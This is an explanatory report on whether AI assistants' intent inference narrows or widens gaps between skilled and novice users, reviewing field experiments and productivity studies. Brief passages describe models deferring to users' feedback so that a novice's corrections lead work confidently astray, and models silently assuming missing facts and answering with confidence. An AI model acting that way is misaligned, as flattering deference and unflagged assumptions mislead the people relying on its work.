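# Does better intent inference in AI assistants narrow or widen the gap between skilled and novice users?

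## What is intent inference, and which of a user's skills could it replace?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT take requests in ordinary language and return text, code, images or finished work. People rarely state everything they want, and intent inference is the assistant's attempt to work out the rest. Developers now treat it as a goal in its own right. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave, says that models must go "beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, highlights the passage that limits this. A model that follows instructions only literally fails where its users most need it, but a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their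 judgment with its own.

If assistants get good at inferring intent, explaining a task badly will hurt a user's results less. Whether that narrows the gap between novice and skilled users, or gives skilled users a better tool, depends on which user skills inference can replace.

### Requests that leave things out

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats a request as underspecified when it omits an essential requirement, so that several valid but inconsistent results remain possible. Leaving things out is not a fault in itself. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) observes that a complete description of an image might need as much detail as the pixels themselves. A good request states what is essential and leaves the rest implicit.

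The information people leave out of their questions is fairly predictable. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, an AI system that searches the literature in many steps and then writes a report. When a researcher rephrased a question after seeing an answer, Wen and colleagues compared the first wording with the last. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last wording included information that the first lacked. Of those 176 first attempts, 45% lacked scope (a period, a place, a population), 37% lacked the precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison. The sample is small, and the logs show only omissions that the researchers noticed and repaired.

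### Two requests for one script

Suppose a small firm buys parts from a supplier, and each keeps a ledger of the supplier's invoices. Reconciling the ledgers means matching each entry in one with its counterpart in the other and explaining any that don't match. The firm's bookkeeper, who has done the job for twenty years, and a newcomer who started on Monday each ask an AI assistant for a script to reconcile the ledgers. Neither attaches the files.

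The bookkeeper asks for a script that matches entries by invoice number, allows dates to differ by up to ten days, counts credit notes (records of the supplier's refunds) as negative amounts, and lists every unmatched entry. She doesn't mention how the files' columns are laid out or whether the day comes before the month, because she doesn't think about files in that way. The newcomer writes, "I need a script that reconciles our ledger with the supplier's." He also omits the file details, along with the months to cover, any mention of credit notes (he has never heard of them), and any preference for a list of unmatched entries over a single total.

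A literal assistant does only what the words state. For the newcomer, it compares the two files line by line and reports every line that differs. The two firms enter the same invoice on different days, so it reports nearly every line as an error. For the bookkeeper, it follows her four rules exactly but misreads the dates. Both users can see that their scripts have failed.

An assistant fills gaps in a request with defaults, the choices it makes when the user has not said what they want. The bookkeeper gets a script that follows her rules and makes a sensible guess about the files, which is all she needs. The newcomer gets a script that pairs entries of equal amount and prints "0 differences". Suppose someone at the firm entered invoice 102, for £250, twice by mistake and never entered invoice 103, also for £250. Each ledger then holds two entries of £250, so the script pairs them and misses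 both errors. A better default would pair entries by invoice number, as a careful bookkeeper would, and reveal both the duplicate and the missing invoice. The newcomer would then get from one vague sentence what took the bookkeeper four rules, so better defaults could replace the skill of knowing which rules to specify.

An assistant that asks clarifying questions, meaning questions about the user's wishes before it answers or acts, can learn facts that no default can supply. For example, it might ask whether the firm takes a discount for early payment, in which case an invoice for £1,000 and a payment of £980 belong together. General knowledge of bookkeeping cannot settle that for a particular firm. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reserves the word "underspecified" for cases like this, where the problem is clear but facts needed to solve it are missing, and calls a request with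 several readings "ambiguous". Ambiguity tends to show in the wording, but missing facts do not, and a model can silently assume values for them and answer with confidence.

Pranav M R and colleagues define the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect without asking. Suppose the script is worth 100 if it treats discounts correctly and 40 if it does not, and the assistant estimates an 80% chance that the firm takes none. Guessing "none" yields 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88 on average. A correct answer yields 100, so the question is worth 12, and the assistant should ask if answering takes the user less than 12 worth of effort. The bookkeeper can answer at once. The newcomer does not know, so the expected result stays at 88 and the question is worth nothing. Clarifying questions spare users from having to think of every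 detail themselves, but they help only if the user knows the answers.

### Three skills

The example draws on three abilities. Specification skill is the ability to tell an AI system precisely what one wants; researchers also study it as prompting skill or AI fluency. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task's subject, here bookkeeping. Checking skill is the ability to tell whether the output is right and fits the purpose.

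Intent inference affects specification skill most directly. Much of what a vague request leaves out is what nearly everyone making that request would want, and a model can learn this from other people's work. The rules the newcomer is missing are ordinary practice found in many textbooks, so a strong assistant also replaces that part of domain expertise. It can't replace knowledge of the particular firm until people share it. Checking is even harder to hand over, because a user who accepts the assistant's guess about what they meant can check that guess only against their own idea of a good result. The newcomer has no such idea, so he reads "0 differences" as good news.

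These skills overlap more in practice than their definitions suggest. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026), a research agenda for software engineering, reports that participants stressed that a well-structured prompt can still fail if it lacks the field's assumptions or the organisation's conventions. On this account, the bookkeeper specifies well because she knows bookkeeping, not because she is good at writing prompts. Checking also depends on subject knowledge. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026), a review of the competencies that researchers need, found that "domain expertise and oversight of AI outputs" was the one reported most often. It groups the two together because detecting subtle errors takes knowledge of the subject. A power-sector trainer interviewed for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, warned that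 outside your own area "you cannot review it, you cannot check".

Knowing about AI does not guarantee using it well. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, notes that a person may know a great deal about AI but rely on it poorly, while someone without technical knowledge may check its output carefully.

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Framing, Judging, Steering*, disagree with part of this picture. They divide good AI use into framing the task before the model runs, judging its output, and steering it with corrections. They expect human work to concentrate in all three as models improve, so specification would stay scarce. The disagreement is partly about what framing includes. Apartsin and Aperstein include choosing which problem is worth solving, which no assistant can infer from a request for a script. Intent inference could replace the skill of putting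 a chosen task into exact words. They also hypothesize that judging carries over between fields less readily than framing, because it is limited by domain knowledge. Their own test used simulated learners and showed only that a grader can score the three skills separately.

### Experience in the job and experience with AI

A user can be skilled in a domain or skilled at using AI, and studies differ in which they measure. An experienced bookkeeper who has never used an AI assistant would rank above a newcomer who uses one every day in a study that sorts people by years in the job, but below him in one that sorts them by fluency with AI. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) notes that the well-known workplace studies, which found larger gains for novices, measured experience in the domain. Potts and Sudhof measured expertise with AI, by having a language model grade how users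 behaved in some 27,000 logged conversations, and did not measure what those users knew about their subjects. The findings that novices gain most and that fluent users gain most can therefore both be true, because a novice in the domain may be fluent with AI.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) tries to separate knowledge of a subject from skill with AI, but may not fully succeed. The study randomly assigned 179 university students, mostly engineering undergraduates, to three days of self-study with either the free version of ChatGPT or ordinary resources. Grades and prior knowledge did not predict who gained from the AI, but "AI interaction competence" did. Anand and Idan define this as the ability to write precise prompts, to filter and verify the output, and to refine it over several rounds. Because the measure combines specification with checking, it cannot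 show how much of the advantage would remain if intent inference can replace only specification. The students were also studying language models, so knowledge of the topic and skill with the tool overlapped more than usual.

### How to measure a gap

The skill gap is the difference in results between stronger and weaker users. Whether it narrows or widens when AI is introduced or improves can depend on how that difference is calculated.

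Suppose a good reconciliation script must meet twenty requirements, and the bookkeeper leaves four unstated while the newcomer leaves twelve. One assistant correctly guesses half of the unstated requirements, and a better one correctly guesses three quarters.

| | Guesses half | Guesses three quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements missed, newcomer | 6 | 3 |
| Requirements missed, bookkeeper | 2 | 1 |
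| Absolute gap | 4 | 2 |
| Ratio | 3 to 1 | 3 to 1 |

The absolute gap in errors has halved, but the newcomer still makes three errors for each one the bookkeeper makes. If she also catches and fixes half of the wrong guesses while he catches none, the ratio is six to one with either assistant. If we count requirements met instead of missed, 18 against 14 becomes 19 against 17, so the ratio narrows too. Measuring speed can reverse the result. If an assistant cuts her time per reconciliation from 60 minutes to 30 and his from 120 to 60, the gap in minutes halves, but the gap in reconciliations finished in an eight-hour day doubles from four to eight.

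Some studies report the spread of results across a whole group, for instance as a standard deviation. The spread doesn't show who is ahead. If the newcomer's script goes from meeting 14 requirements to meeting 20 while the bookkeeper's stays at 17, the two have changed places but the spread is unchanged.

The table rests on the assumption that the assistant guesses equally well for both users, which is doubtful. Yang and colleagues tested three models released in 2024 and early 2025 on requirements that the prompt did not mention. The models reliably met 41.1% of them overall, 70.7% of those about format, and only 22.9% of the conditional ones, which apply in some circumstances. The bookkeeper leaves out format, while the newcomer leaves out the credit notes and late postings, which are conditional. Stronger models guessed more of the requirements in that study, so these percentages have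 presumably risen since. But if models still guess format better than conditional requirements, inference fills in the skilled user's omissions better than the newcomer's.

### Two expectations

One might expect novices to gain most from better intent inference, because the assistant supplies what they cannot articulate. If it correctly guessed every unstated requirement, being better at specifying requirements would give a user no advantage. The workplace studies lend this expectation some support. *Verified, not generated* (2026), which reviews them, finds that AI made users' results more equal where it supplied expertise that weaker users lacked, or where its output was reliably good on the task.

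The other expectation is that skilled users gain most, because they direct a stronger tool better. The same review finds that AI widened gaps or did harm where users had to decide for themselves what to accept. Skilled users may also attempt more. Once the bookkeeper no longer has to explain one reconciliation, the next request may be for a script that covers all forty suppliers and three currencies, while the newcomer still wants the one. On a five-point scale of task complexity, the most fluent users in Potts and Sudhof's conversations averaged 3.1 and the least fluent 1.5. A user's intent can also be mistaken. The newcomer may sincerely want the two totals to agree, and an assistant that infers this perfectly and makes them agree has not helped him. *AI as Equalizer or Amplifier?* (2025) describes how models tend to defer to the user's feedback, so that an expert's corrections improve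 the work with each round and a novice's can lead it confidently astray.

Wrong inferences about the user, as opposed to the task, can also hurt novices. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of AI-assisted test-taking, found that novices often copied the exam questions into their queries, which made their queries longer and more jargon-heavy than those of experts. An assistant that judged expertise from wording would have mistaken these novices for experts and given them terse, technical answers.

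Most of the evidence bears only indirectly on these expectations, because most studies compare people who have AI with people who have none, and few compare better inference with worse. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024) is a partial exception. Its framework splits the gain from an improved model into a model effect, which users get with unchanged prompts, and a prompting effect, which comes from prompt adaptation, or rewriting prompts to suit the new model. Studies that compare having AI with having none can't make this split. When newcomers catch up after a firm gives its staff an assistant for the first time, the cause may be what the assistant knows about the trade or how well it guesses what they meant, and such a comparison can't distinguish the two.

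## Did the first AI assistants help novices more than experts?

The belief that AI helps novices most rests largely on four studies of customer support staff, software developers, professional writers and consultants. The studies ran between 2020 and 2023, and AI companies have since replaced every model the participants used, so the size of the gains is out of date. In a fifth study, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues gave a 2025 model to adults in Argentina.

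All five studies found that AI narrowed the skill gap on most tasks, but they differ in how much the user had to tell the tool. Support staff never wrote to it, the writers could paste in an assignment someone else had written, and the Argentine participants had to relay questions to the assistant. If AI narrowed gaps mainly by working out what people meant, it should have narrowed them little where users didn't have to explain anything.

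### Tools that needed no request

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 people who answered technical questions by chat for a large software company. The customers were American small-business owners. A chat took about 40 minutes, and workers spent most of that time finding out what was wrong. In the autumn and winter of 2020–21, the company introduced a tool that ran on OpenAI's language model GPT-3. During each chat, the tool suggested replies and showed links to the company's technical documents. The worker could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it.

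Staff got the tool at different times, partly because only two people ran the training sessions. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare changes in the results of workers who had the tool with changes among workers still waiting for it. Managers chose who went first and might have favoured stronger workers, but an earlier pilot, in which the company gave the tool to a random half of about fifty workers, produced similar results.

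With the tool, workers resolved 0.30 more issues per hour on average, a rise of 15% from 1.97. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also sorted workers by skill into fifths, based on their speed, share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction before the tool arrived. The lowest fifth resolved 0.5 more issues per hour, a gain of 36%, which implies a rise from about 1.4 to about 1.9. The top fifth did not change significantly. Newer workers also gained more, with people in their first month resolving 0.7 more issues per hour and people with more than a year in the job showing no gain. The first draft of the study, from April 2023, gave slightly different figures of 14% on average and 34% for novices.

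The weakest workers improved while the best stayed at the same level, so the skill gap in issues per hour narrowed both in absolute terms and as a ratio. If regression to the mean, the tendency of people to recover from a bad spell without help, explained this, the top performers' output should also have fallen after the tool arrived, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such drop.

The best workers resolved a slightly smaller share of issues and their customers were slightly less satisfied, perhaps because the suggestions distracted them or because sending an adequate reply was easier than writing a better one. They still followed the suggestions more often over time, as weaker workers did. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, also reports evidence that generative AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

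The weaker workers' gains seem to have come from strong workers' expertise, which the tool passed on. Its developer trained it on past customer chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. Top performers ask customers more questions before offering a solution, so they waste less time solving the wrong problem. Software trained on their chats can suggest such questions to workers who would not have thought of them. The tool inferred the customer's intent from the customer's own messages, so workers did not have to describe the problem to it, and new workers who could not have done so were at no disadvantage.

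Several findings fit this account. Weaker workers' chats became more like those of stronger workers. The tool saved the most time, about 14%, on moderately rare problems, which individual workers had seldom seen but the training chats still covered. It saved about 10% on the most common problems, such as payroll and account access. Newcomers who had the tool from the start were resolving 2.5 issues per hour within two months, while those without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

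Workers also kept some of the expertise. When technical failures cut off the suggestions, people who had used the tool for three months still finished chats faster than before they got it. Those who had mostly ignored the suggestions showed no such gain. Failures were rare, so the estimates are noisy, but the gain would not have lasted through the failures if the tool had only done the work for people.

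GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, required equally little from its users in those years. It suggested how to complete the code that a developer was typing, so the unfinished code served as the request. Walsh, in *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, describes an analysis by Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and four co-authors of trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Microsoft gave Copilot to a random group of developers and withheld it from the rest for seven months, and Accenture did the same for four months. The manufacturer introduced it team by team. The trials included 4,867 developers in total, according to Cruces and colleagues. Across the three firms, access to Copilot raised the number of completed tasks by 26%. Recent hires and junior developers completed 27% to 39% more tasks, and senior developers 8% to 13% more.

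The ratio of seniors' output to juniors' therefore fell, but the absolute gap may not have. If a senior finishes three times as many tasks as a junior, a 10% gain for the senior and a 30% gain for the junior add the same number of tasks. Newer and more junior developers were also more likely to use Copilot, so their larger gain reflects both wider use and a greater benefit from using it. Cui and Demirer's team had no access to the code and couldn't judge its quality, so a novice who accepted faulty code still counted as completing a task.

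### Assignments that users could paste in

People who wrote with ChatGPT in early 2023 did have to ask for what they wanted, but the request was almost ready-made. Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, recruited 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the texts from 1 to 7 without knowing who had access to AI. Access cut the average time by 40% and raised average quality by 18%.

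Noy and Zhang measured inequality by how well a person's first grade predicted the second. The correlation between the two grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. The correlation shows how far an early lead persists, but not how large that lead is in points. With ChatGPT, people with low first grades gained one to two points while people with high first grades kept their grades, so quality converged. Both groups saved about ten minutes.

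Quality converged because so many people submitted text written mostly by ChatGPT. A third of those with access to it said they submitted its first answer unedited. Just over half said they edited it, but most of these were active for no more than two minutes after pasting the text in. Longer editing did not bring higher grades, and the people who used ChatGPT scored no better than its raw output, which the graders also marked. With GPT-3.5 and tasks of this kind, a person's own writing skill added almost nothing.

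As Noy and Zhang point out, this depended on tasks that a short, self-contained prompt could describe. Whoever wrote the assignment had already specified the task, but much real work starts from vaguer aims, and workers must decide for themselves what to do. In a survey two weeks later, about a third of the people who were not using ChatGPT in their jobs said it was no use there, mostly because it lacked knowledge particular to their work, such as facts about their customers or products. Noy and Zhang expected human skill to matter more outside their experiment.

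For consultants, whether AI helped depended on the task. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 758 people at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom had GPT-4. The working paper came out in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026 (Harvard D3, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026), when GPT-4 was three years old. The "jagged frontier" is the uneven boundary of what AI can do. AI handles some tasks well and fails at others that seem no harder, and users can't easily see where the boundary runs.

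On tasks inside the boundary, according to Cruces and colleagues' summary of the published figures, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that was more than 40% higher in quality. Those who had scored in the lower half beforehand improved by about 43%, and those in the upper half by about 17%. Because the two groups started from different scores, these percentages don't directly show how much the gap narrowed. If the lower half began at 4 on a ten-point scale and the upper half at 6, these gains would take them to 5.7 and 7.0, and the upper half's lead would fall from 2 points to 1.3. Some of the lower half's gain may also be recovery from an unusually poor first attempt.

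Dell'Acqua and colleagues also chose one task to fall outside the boundary. Consultants had to advise a company using a spreadsheet and interview notes, and the notes held details that changed what the figures meant. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without. Better intent inference would probably not have helped them, because an assistant can understand a consultant's question and still analyse the data wrongly. The result then depends on whether the consultant checks the analysis.

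### Passing on the boss's questions

The experiment in Argentina comes closest to testing what users themselves must supply, because Cruces and colleagues withheld part of the task from the assistant. They recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 between September and November 2025 and gave a random half of them access to an assistant that ran on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since superseded. They compared people by schooling. The less-educated group (520 people) had finished high school and, at most, less than half of a further course. The more-educated group (654 people) had got past the halfway point, and most had a degree or diploma. Studies inside firms can't make this comparison well, since employers tend to hire people with similar schooling for the same job. Schooling also differs from experience in a trade or fluency with AI, and the task required no industry-specific knowledge.

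Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss, with a report attached, and had to write a reply. In one version, a burger business has two branches, and customers of the North branch complain about slow deliveries. The boss asks whether the delivery platform is to blame, whether the branch has had more orders, whether anything else in the report matters, and what to do. According to the report, couriers take about the same time for both branches, but the North branch takes 29 minutes to prepare an order and the South branch takes 18. The North's two grill cooks have worked there for half a month on average, compared with four months in the South.

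The assistant had the report but not the email, so a user had to tell it what the boss wanted to know. A short tutorial demonstrated this with a practice task about a map. Participants typed "Solve the task" and got a description of the map instead of the answer, because the assistant didn't have the instructions. The tutorial also explained that they could give the assistant the full instructions and copy its text into their own answer. Users therefore had to specify the task with some care, but they could do most of this by pasting in the whole email.

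The table gives the results in standard deviations. Zero is the average score of less-educated people without AI, and one unit is the standard deviation of their scores.

| Outcome | Access to AI during the task | Less education | More education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the task | No | 0 | 0.548 | 0.548 |
| | Yes | 1.242 | 1.382 | 0.139 |
| Found the cause of the problem | No | 49.5% | 64.7% | 15.2 points |
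| | Yes | 84.1% | 88.1% | 4.0 points |
| Score on later questions, without AI | No | 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| | Yes | 0.171 | 0.371 | 0.200 |

AI closed three quarters of the gap in task scores between more-educated and less-educated people. The remaining gap of 0.139 standard deviations could be due to chance (p = 0.11). If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person from the more-educated group would beat about 71% of the less-educated group when nobody has AI, and about 55% when everybody does. Less-educated people with the assistant did far better than more-educated people without it.

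The ratio between the two groups' failure rates hardly changed. Without AI, 50.5% of the less educated and 35.3% of the more educated missed the cause of the problem, a ratio of 1.4 to 1. With AI, the figures were 15.9% and 11.9%, or 1.3 to 1. The assistant prevented most of the failures in both groups, but the less educated were still about a third more likely to fail. The gap in time didn't narrow either. The less educated saved about 1.0 minute and the more educated about 1.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

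A language model graded the answers, so the grades could have favoured text written by AI. But when Cruces and colleagues had two economics students grade a tenth of the answers by hand, without telling them that some participants had used an assistant, the students' average marks agreed closely with the model's (a correlation of 0.95). The sample is more likely to have distorted the results. About a third of the eligible people who started did not finish, and everyone needed a personal computer, so the less-educated participants were probably more at ease with computers than others with the same schooling.

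After the task, Cruces and colleagues took the assistant away and asked everyone an open question about what had caused the problem, to be answered as if the boss had not yet read the reply, and two multiple-choice questions about the report. People who had used AI did no worse than the others. Among the less educated, those who had used AI did slightly better than those who had worked alone, by 0.171 standard deviations, entirely because of the open question. But the gap between the more and less educated was 0.200 among people who had used AI, which is not reliably smaller than the 0.300 among those who had not. The assistant had brought the two groups' answers close together during the task, but it did not do the same for what they could explain unaided.

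How much people retained seems to depend on how quickly they worked. Among participants who sought the assistant's help with most of the task, quick and slow workers handed in equally good answers, but the slow workers scored 0.73 on the later questions and the quick ones 0.07. People chose their own pace, so the slower ones may have been more conscientious, although the difference remained after Cruces and colleagues controlled for education, age and work experience. All of these questions came minutes after the task and concerned the same report, so they don't test whether anyone would do better on a new problem.

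The chat logs help explain why the gap shrank so much. Of the 562 people with access to the assistant, 471 used it. In both education groups, users sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61% of the task, weighting the boss's questions and the proposed solution by their share of the marks. This share was the measure most closely tied to success. On its own it accounted for 42% of the variation in scores, compared with about 10% for detailed instructions on how to reason and 4% for detailed instructions on how to draft the reply. These are associations, and users who asked about everything may have been more diligent in other ways. Still, passing on the questions seems to have mattered most, and less educated users did that as fully as more educated ones.

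The more educated wrote somewhat better requests. They gave more detailed instructions on how to reason, and 22% of them developed the task over several substantial messages, against 14% of the less educated. They were also less likely to copy the assistant's text whole (60% against 70%) and more likely to mix it with their own. Cruces and colleagues think these differences help explain the remaining gap. Their figures give little support to the explanation about copying, since people who copied everything scored slightly higher on average than people who mixed in their own words. Some of the remaining gap may come from differences in whether people used the assistant, as 19% of the less educated and 14% of the more educated never did.

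### What a comparison with no AI leaves out

All five studies compare having AI with having none, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from the model's knowledge and how much from its interpretation of requests. The support tool and Copilot narrowed the gap even though their users wrote no requests, so the effect does not require interpreting requests. Novices using them gained from the tools' expertise and perhaps their speed.

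Participants in the writing experiment had clear assignments, so an assistant better at inferring intent would have had little to infer. Better inference might do more in ordinary work, where requests are vaguer, though not necessarily for novices. Cruces and colleagues cite several studies, including a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs, in which stronger users gained more from AI.

Comparing the studies by date doesn't help identify a trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4.1, because the people, tasks and measures changed along with the model. The support study comes closest to comparing versions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers who joined later, and so got a more recently updated tool, gained about as much in their first month as those who had joined earlier. But the updates covered only a few months and weren't meant to improve intent inference.

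On the Argentine task, the gap between more and less educated people was only 0.139 standard deviations when both had GPT-4.1. A better assistant can't narrow it by more than that unless the less educated overtake the more educated. Widening has no such limit, and Cruces and colleagues warn that the narrowing could weaken or reverse as models become more capable.

In the logs, users in both groups left about 39% of the task out of their requests and presumably did much of that part alone. An assistant with better intent inference could have asked what else the boss wanted to know and helped with that part too. Less educated users would probably have gained more from this, because schooling matters most in unaided work and because they could have answered the question by pasting in the email.

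## When do stronger users gain more?

In some studies, AI helped people who were already doing well, while weaker users gained little or did worse. There are fewer of these studies than studies in which the gap narrowed, and their quality is uneven. A trial in Kenya is the most useful because the researchers recorded what people asked the assistant, what it advised and what they then did.

### Which advice Kenyan business owners followed

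*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment with 640 owners of small businesses, such as fast-food stands, poultry farms and cybercafes. Nine in ten made a monthly profit of between about $15 and $340. Half the owners, chosen at random, got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. The other half got a written business guide, which only one owner later mentioned.

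On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to the revenue and profit that owners reported. But the estimated effects differed between owners above and below the median of earlier performance, a comparison Otis and colleagues had planned in advance. The weaker half did about 8% worse than similar owners without the adviser, a loss that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The stronger half did about 15% better, but that estimate is noisier and could be due to chance (p = 0.07). *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version that *Management Science* accepted, reports a loss of nearly 10% for the weaker half and says that strong owners "may have benefited by over 15%".

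Effects of that size would widen the gap in both absolute and relative terms. If a stall making $50 a month loses 10% and a shop making $150 gains 15%, they end up making $45 and about $173, so the difference grows from $100 to about $128 and the ratio from 3 to 3.8. The skill that mattered seems to have been business skill. Owners who had used ChatGPT before the trial responded no differently from those who had not, although only about a fifth had used such a tool.

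Otis and colleagues looked for the cause in the 4,810 messages that owners sent. Strong and weak owners sent similar numbers of messages, of about 14 words each, on the same mix of subjects. A program that classified owners as strong or weak did no better than chance, using either their messages or the adviser's answers.

Weak and strong owners did report making different changes to their businesses. Each owner with the adviser received about two dozen suggestions, some generic and some particular to the business. Among weak owners, 39% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and those with it were 12 percentage points more likely to do so. Strong owners described more specific changes, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe or finding a source of power for blackouts. Discounts and advertising cost money immediately and pay off only if they bring in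 enough customers.

This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the explanation has changed once. In a draft from February 2024, Otis and colleagues concluded that weak owners did worse because they asked for help with harder problems. The later comparison of questions doesn't support that conclusion, though a program trained on a few hundred people's messages could miss subtle differences. Strong owners may also have had more money to act on good ideas. Still, if the two groups did ask in similar ways, a difference in specification skill cannot explain why one gained and the other lost.

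### Debates and articles

In the writing experiment described earlier, weak writers caught up by pasting ChatGPT's text. Debaters can't do that, because they have to answer whatever an opponent says. Roldán-Monés (2024), in *When GenAI increases inequality*, gave randomly chosen students ChatGPT to prepare for one-on-one debates in a university competition. Expert judges who did not know about the experiment scored recordings of the debates. According to *Can generative AI increase inequalities in the workplace?*, an account of the results by Esade, the business school where Roldán-Monés works, the average gain was small enough to be due to chance. Students of higher academic ability gained significantly more than the rest, and those of lower ability did not gain at all. Esade attributes this to stronger students interpreting what ChatGPT gave them instead of merely repeating it.

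*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on how far AI lets people do someone else's job. The participants were 78 employees of IG Group, a British financial trading firm: 12 web analysts, who write articles for the firm's website; 26 marketing specialists, who knew roughly what the analysts did; and 40 technologists, such as software developers and data scientists. Each outlined an article and then wrote it. Some, chosen at random, had AI tools, and IG executives graded the results from 1 to 5. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, and Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) give the average grades.

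| | Web analysts | Marketers | Technologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline, without AI | 3.82 | 3.04 | 3.02 |
| Outline, with AI | 4.12 | 4.18 | 4.05 |
| Article, with AI | 3.96 | 3.92 | 3.4 |

On outlines, AI shrank the absolute gap between analysts and technologists from 0.80 points to 0.07. On articles, the marketers with AI came within 0.04 points of the analysts, but the technologists scored about 3.4 with or without it. The technologists' gap did not close, which is weaker evidence for widening than the Kenyan result. The analysts' averages also come from very few people, since only some of the twelve had AI. Across all participants, however, writing took 22 minutes with AI and 87 without.

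Many technologists pasted the AI's text into their articles unchanged. If their grade is roughly what an unedited draft deserved, the analysts and marketers added half a point by revising theirs. Olga Pirog, IG's former head of data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that marketers "knew what good content looked like" but lacked experience of writing it, while the technologists couldn't judge the output. The marketers had the checking skill but lacked the skill to produce an article, which the tool supplied.

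### Developers with and without experience

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, studied 160,097 developers who publish code on GitHub. They had no record of who used AI, so they trained a program to recognise AI-written code. Their human examples were mostly functions (short, self-contained blocks of code) from 2018, before capable AI coding tools existed. They created the AI examples by having one language model describe each human function in English and another write new code from the description. They then ran the program on code published between 2019 and 2024.

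Daniotti and colleagues studied code in the programming language Python and found that AI wrote about 29% of American developers' new functions by the end of 2024. They compared each developer's output in quarters with more and less AI use. Going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits, which are saved changes to a project. Senior developers accounted for the whole association, with 6.2% more commits, while early-career developers showed no significant change. Yet newcomers to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced for only 27%. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that senior developers spot mistakes in AI-written code faster, but they did not test this. They also did not assign AI use at random, and a developer who starts an ambitious project may use more AI and commit more code for that reason alone.

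In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI, which mostly meant the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

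The experts slowed down more on tasks they knew better, and they reported that the AI made little use of the unwritten knowledge a project depends on. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. In separate preliminary tests on these projects, AI agents working alone could often write the core of a solution but left out documentation, broke style rules and skipped important tests. People who know a project would expect an agent to handle these things without being told, so better intent inference might have spared the experts some cleanup.

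Becker and colleagues' trial found that AI slowed experts down, but it included no novices, so it doesn't show that AI narrows the skill gap. A beginner on the same projects might have sped up, slowed down even more or been unable to finish. Becker and colleagues expected that AI could substantially speed up work in unfamiliar code.

The slowdown finding is also out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR estimates that AI reduced task time by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new recruits. Both estimates could be due to chance, and the larger reduction for returning developers is not evidence about skill because the two groups worked on different kinds of projects.

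METR regards the new data as unreliable and thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than measured. Between 30% and 50% of developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and some people refused to take part. The people who expect most from AI are therefore missing from the trial. If they also use it best, the trial understates how much strong users gain.

Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains. But the developers in the first trial overestimated their gains by about 40 percentage points, and the survey can't show whether experienced users gain more or only believe they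 do.

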